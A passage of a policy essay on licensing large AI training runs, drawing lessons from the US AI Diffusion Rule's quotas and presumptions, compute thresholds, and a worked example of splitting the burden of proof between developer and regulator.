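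Under the rule as written, a Swiss company that applied after its country had used up its quota faced a policy of denial, while a Chinese company faced only a presumption of denial. Officials probably didn't intend to treat the Swiss company more harshly. In explaining the rule, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote of a "presumption of denial" for certain large quantities, so an exporter could reasonably wonder whether strong evidence would help above the quota. The order of applications also mattered, because two equally safe data centers could get opposite answers if the first one used up the quota.

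A company could avoid the country's quota by proving that it was secure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that a company that met requirements on ownership, cybersecurity, staff and suppliers could get "validated" status and its own allocation, which didn't count against the country's. This was the rule's best feature for anyone designing a license for training runs, because it let companies avoid a crude limit on quantity by providing evidence about themselves.

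The rule's presumption of denial for model weights applied to companies headquartered outside the United States and the eighteen partners, but the rule exempted any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best model whose weights were already public. As public models improved, the threshold would have risen without a new rule. A law on training runs could set its threshold the same way to avoid covering ordinary runs as technology advances, though a dangerous public model would then raise the threshold for everyone.

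CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* criticized the effect of the quotas on countries such as India, Indonesia and Malaysia, which had built their AI plans around access to more chips. Malaysia had been on course to become the third-largest data center country by 2026. A uniform quota is simple to administer, but it does not account for a country's population, its existing industry or the risk that chips will end up elsewhere.

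The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded it in November 2026, although Morrison Foerster, another law firm, notes that a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of some chip controls survived. For about eighteen months, exporters couldn't tell from the published presumptions how officials would treat them.

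Ball and Ramakrishnan object more generally to dividing AI models by computation. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at programming but almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Models like it improve when they have more time to work on an answer, and a limit on training computation doesn't count the computation used to answer. Training computation is also difficult to count, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include failed attempts or the computation another model used to write training data. Developers could exploit these choices to stay just below the limit.

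Some would rather regulate large developers, identified for example by their annual spending on AI research, than regulate training runs by the computation they use. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by using spending to decide who needs a license and computation to decide which presumption applies. A large developer with an efficient new method would still have to submit its plan, even for a small run.

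### Splits by type, issue and date

Setting the presumption by type of run would resemble section 742.4(b)(7) of the export rules, which treats civilian and military uses differently. Officials might presume approval for a model trained only on weather records and denial for a general-purpose model. The category should depend on the training data, which officials can inspect, rather than on the developer's stated aim. It should also reflect the danger, since a narrow model trained on virus genomes could be riskier than a chatbot.

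Splitting the burden of proof by issue would let lawmakers place each part on the side with better access to the evidence. The developer might have to prove that the run is safe, while the regulator could refuse a safe run only by proving that nobody needs it. This would avoid a difficulty in the EU's chemical rules, which require the applicant to show that no suitable alternative exists. The regulator would have to name a specific model that could do the job and show that the intended users had access to it. The developer would still have to explain what the new model was for, because officials can't look for an alternative without knowing the intended use.

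Such a rule suits a moratorium better than an ordinary safety law, because it lets officials refuse training runs that are safe. It also does not help a developer who has a strong case that the run is needed but a weak case that it is safe.

Splitting the burden of proof by date lets it change as knowledge improves. American drug law changed this way, though without a plan. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required companies to prove that their drugs worked and get FDA approval before selling them. US policy on H200 exports moved the other way in January 2026, after a presidential announcement.

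Lawmakers could instead write a change of presumption into the original law. A presumption of denial might expire after two years unless Congress renewed it, which would address the fear that a temporary refusal will become permanent. But developers might then wait for the deadline instead of paying for safety research. If the presumption changed from approval to denial, they would hurry to begin runs before the change. Tying the change to evidence would be better. For example, approval could become the presumption for runs of a given size once officials had tested ten finished models of that size and found adequate safeguards.

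### A split rule applied to one run

A hypothetical developer has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and wants a license for 10²⁷. The reviewer thinks the run has a 60% chance of being acceptably safe. Suppose the law presumes approval for the first 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP unless the regulator shows that the run is more likely than not unsafe. Beyond that, the developer must prove safety by clear and convincing evidence, set here at a probability of 75%. The law also requires strong security from the first day.

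If the reviewer is equally confident about the first stage, the regulator's case reaches only 40% and the developer may start. The developer's 60% isn't enough for the rest, so the license ends after a fifth of the planned computation, which takes about 80 days on 75,000 H200 chips. The developer can then test the partly trained model and apply again. If the results raise the reviewer's confidence to 80%, the run continues. If confidence stays at 60%, the run stops and the developer keeps the model it has.

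A presumption of denial for the whole run would have produced no model to test, and a presumption of approval would have allowed all 10²⁷ FLOP without another decision. The split rule yields new evidence at a lower risk than full approval, but its drafters would have to prevent some obvious evasions. The limit has to apply to all the computation spent on a model, including earlier stages, or the developer could restart from its last checkpoint and claim another 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit also shouldn't be defined as twice the developer's previous run, because four doublings would take the developer from 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, with a presumption of approval each time.

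The first stage could still fail the error-cost rule. Suppose it is worth $2 billion, because it produces a useful model and better evidence, and a catastrophe would again cost $10 trillion. The threshold is about 0.02%. If the reviewer assigns a 60% probability to a risk of 0.01% and a 40% probability to a risk of 0.1%, the average risk is about 0.05%, more than twice the threshold. The regulator would lose under the split rule, even though refusal would be the better decision. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to set the first limit low enough that even a pessimistic reviewer would expect little danger below it, or let the regulator stop the first stage with weaker evidence.
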